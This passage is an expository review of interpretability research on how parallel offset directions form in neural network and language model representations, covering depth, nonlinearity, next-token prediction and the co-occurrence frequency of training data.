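The cosine overshoots before it settles. In this example, the interaction at first grows at only 4% of the shape component's rate, so it has grown by a third by the time the shape component is 1,000 times its original size. If the two started out equal, the cosine is then above 0.99. Once the shape component's growth slows, the interaction catches up and the cosine falls to 0.67.

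The maximum cosine depends on the size of the initial weights. If both components start at the same size, the exact solution of Yang and colleagues gives a maximum of about 0.999 when γλ starts at 0.001, 0.92 when it starts at 0.1, and 0.67, the final value, when it starts at 10. The cosine also stays near 1 for longer when the initial weights are smaller, because the interaction has to grow from a smaller value. A network with tiny initial weights could therefore look perfectly factorized for an entire training run, even though its cosine would fall with more training.

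Shai and colleagues' transformers fit this pattern. They adopted a factored code early in training and expanded it later when modeling the data required interactions.

### Depth

With more hidden layers, the targets matter more. For L hidden layers, the ratio in the last one settles at

ν_x^(1/(L+1)) · ν_y^(L/(L+1))

With the same inputs and targets as before, the final cosine is 0.67 with one hidden layer, 0.79 with four and 0.83 with ten, approaching the targets' cosine of 0.85. Within one network, the cosine moves layer by layer from the inputs' value towards the last layer's. If the targets' offsets are less parallel than the inputs', depth makes the offsets less parallel.

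Yang and colleagues tested these predictions on small convolutional networks with two to eight blocks, trained on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres. Deeper networks and later layers had more parallel shape offsets at the end of training, and larger initial weights lowered the maximum cosine. They also compared two areas of the monkey visual system, using recordings for boats, tables, fruits and animals, which cover the four combinations of natural or artificial and limbed or limbless. The cosines were about 0.68 higher in the inferior temporal cortex than in area V4, which comes earlier in visual processing. Classifiers transferred with an accuracy of 0.60 to 0.66 in the inferior temporal cortex and 0.37 to 0.39 in V4, which is below chance.

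Word tokens are an extreme case of this theory because a token's number carries no information about its meaning. "King", "queen", "roi" and "reine" start out equally far apart, with ν_x = 1, so all the parallelism must come from the targets. If the next-word statistics had the interaction of the four-word example, ν_y = 0.25, the cosine between the gender offsets would end at 0.33 with one hidden layer and approach 0.6 with many. A real language model is far from this linear network, but the calculation suggests that offsets with a cosine well below 1 can be the correct result of training.

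### Nonlinearity

In a real network, each feed-forward block applies a nonlinear function to its values, which can create an interaction from an additive input, as a single ReLU unit does with s + c. Yang and colleagues prove a general result for very wide networks. With ReLU, leaky ReLU (which shrinks negative values instead of removing them) or the S-shaped error function, applying the function never moves the cosine between offsets further from zero, so a positive cosine stays the same or falls.

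The activation function also affects the cosine at the end of training. With the error function, the final cosine is close to that of the linear network, while with ReLU it depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. When the targets have no interaction, a linear network always ends with a cosine of 1. A ReLU network reaches 1 only if the interaction in the inputs is no larger than the shape component, and its cosine approaches −1 if the interaction dominates the inputs. These ReLU results assume that shape and colour are equally strong.

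To test the effect of nonlinearity, the researchers used Gemma 4 E2B, a small open language model from Google, and 18 pairs of languages, such as English and Spanish. Each pair had 80 translated words, such as "water" and "agua". They replaced the nonlinear function in the last feed-forward block with a linear one, ran the words through the model again, and measured the offsets in the final layer's output.

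| Measure | Original model | Nonlinearity removed |
|---|---|---|
| Average cosine between language offsets | 0.207 | 0.242 |
| Probe accuracy on new words | 94.4% | 95.3% |

The cosine rose for all 18 language pairs, and probe accuracy fell only for French and Spanish, from 85.0% to 83.8%. The rise fits the theory but is small. Removing one nonlinearity leaves the cosine far below 1, so most of the interaction comes from either the other layers or the training data. Also, the proof compares values just before and after the function, while the test measures the whole residual stream, including everything earlier layers added.

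The probe does well despite the low cosine because it learns from 40 words at once, which averages out much of what is specific to each word.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *Make Haste Slowly*, offer a different account of ReLU networks. They trained one to name the properties of objects, some of which held in every context and some only in one. The network learned groups of hidden units that were active in several contexts, though it could have learned a separate module for each context. Each group introduced errors that other groups corrected. Adding contexts or layers strengthened the tendency to share units across contexts. The network shares units because those that serve several contexts receive more training signal and reduce the error sooner.

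In a simpler task, Jarvis and colleagues gave a network a choice between a linear rule and the XOR of two inputs. The network used whichever solution it could learn faster, and it switched to XOR even though a linear boundary could still separate the classes. Mixed selectivity can appear, then, when the task doesn't need it. Under this account, depth promotes reusing units in new combinations, which is different from making offsets parallel.

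### Why predicting the next token favours parallel offsets

For language models, the main theoretical argument comes from Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*. They treat each word as a list of binary concepts, and each context as fixing some of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" fixes royalty but leaves gender open, so either "king" or "queen" can follow.

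Part of the argument resembles the one for word embeddings. If the odds of male against female are the same whatever values the other concepts take, every gender offset between unembeddings must have the same dot product with the embedding of any context that leaves gender open. The offsets are therefore equal within the space that these context embeddings span. The odds stay the same if the concepts are independent of one another, which is rarely true in language.

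The other part does not require this independence. After a context that fixes gender as female, the probability of "king" should be nearly zero. A softmax, the function that turns scores into probabilities, never gives exactly zero, so training keeps increasing the gap between the scores. Each gender offset therefore keeps growing, and every update adds multiples of the same two context vectors, one for male contexts and one for female. As the offsets grow, their initial differences matter less, and the cosine between them approaches 1. The researchers prove this for gradient descent on this part of the problem. If the context vectors are also trained, the context offsets align with the word offsets.

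In simulations with three to seven concepts, the average cosine between the unembedding offsets for a concept ranged from 0.97 to more than 0.99. In Llama 2, the average offset between French and Spanish sentences matched the French–Spanish unembedding offset better than it matched the offsets for other concepts, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations.

The result conflicts less with the work of Yang and colleagues than it seems to. In the part of the problem that Jiang and colleagues isolate, the context fully determines the concept and nothing else affects the target, so the targets have no interaction. The formula for the final cosine also gives 1 in that case. The theories differ on ordinary next-word prediction, where the effect of gender on the odds of one word can depend on the others. The proof covers only the last layer and describes a limit that training may approach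 very slowly.

### How often words have to occur together

If training builds these directions from co-occurrence, relations whose terms often appear together should become linear first. Merullo, Smith and colleagues tested this in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025). They searched about 2 trillion tokens of training text for about 10,000 names and terms, and counted how often the two halves of a fact, such as "France" and "Paris", occurred in the same training sequence. They measured how linear 24 factual relations were at eight points in the training of two OLMo models, and in the finished GPT-J.

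Their measure covers more than parallel offsets. For each relation, they estimate a matrix W and a vector b such that W·s + b approximates the activation from which the model predicts the answer, where s is the subject's activation in a middle layer. To test the map, they use it to edit subject activations. For example, they edit the activation of "Miles Davis" to try to make the model say he plays the guitar instead of the trumpet. The causality score is the proportion of edits that work.

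Parallel offsets of equal length are the special case of the map Wx + b in which W is the identity matrix, so every vector shifts by b. In general, W can be any matrix, and the offsets need not be parallel. For example, a 90-degree rotation is linear and takes (1, 0) to (0, 1) and (0, 1) to (−1, 0), but the two offsets, (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), are perpendicular.

How often subject and object occurred together correlated at 0.82 with the causality score, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for that of the object. Above a certain average count, nearly every relation had a score over 0.9:

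| Model | Co-occurrences needed, on average |
|---|---|
| OLMo 7B | about 1,000 |
| GPT-J 6B | about 2,000 |
| OLMo 1B | about 4,000 |

The number of examples needed for parallel directions to form was the same early and late in training, so whether they formed depended on how many examples the model had seen, not how capable it had become. Larger models may need fewer examples, but Merullo and colleagues note that three models are too few to be sure.

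The score did not always match the model's accuracy. OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but only 44% of the edits worked. A star and its constellation occurred together only about 21 times on average. For countries and their typical foods, the score reached 65% when the model's accuracy was only 42%. A model can evidently recall facts without a linear map for the relation, and can have most of the map before it answers reliably.

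The evidence is correlational, because nobody retrained the models with altered frequencies. Relations that appear more often may also be simpler. For example, stars belong to many constellations with little in common, whereas countries differ in ways that many texts describe. Comparing checkpoints helps separate frequency from simplicity, since the same relation can be below the frequency threshold at one checkpoint and above it at a later one.

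### Where the measurements depart from the theory

In the experiment that motivated the work of Yang and colleagues, a small convolutional network was trained on the coloured shapes. The cosine between its shape offsets rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1, whereas theories that describe only the end of training predict a steady approach to 1. The labels contained an interaction with ν_y = 0.125, which by itself would give a cosine of 0.78, so a cosine of 1 was not the right outcome.

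Measurements from language models are even lower. The language offsets in Gemma have an average cosine of 0.207, and the noun–verb offsets in Pythia have an expected cosine of about 0.25. Interactions in the text, nonlinear layers, rare words and outsized coordinates could all contribute, but studying a single finished model can't reveal how much each one contributes. The exact theory covers two balanced binary concepts and a square loss, while language models learn thousands of unequal concepts with a different loss.

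One could separate some of these causes by tracking the PS of the same concepts across saved checkpoints of a model such as OLMo, whose training data is public. If Jiang and colleagues are right, the score should keep rising. If Yang and colleagues are right, it should peak and then decline for concepts whose effects on the next word interact. If frequency is the main limit, each concept's score should rise as its word pairs accumulate, whatever the stage of training.
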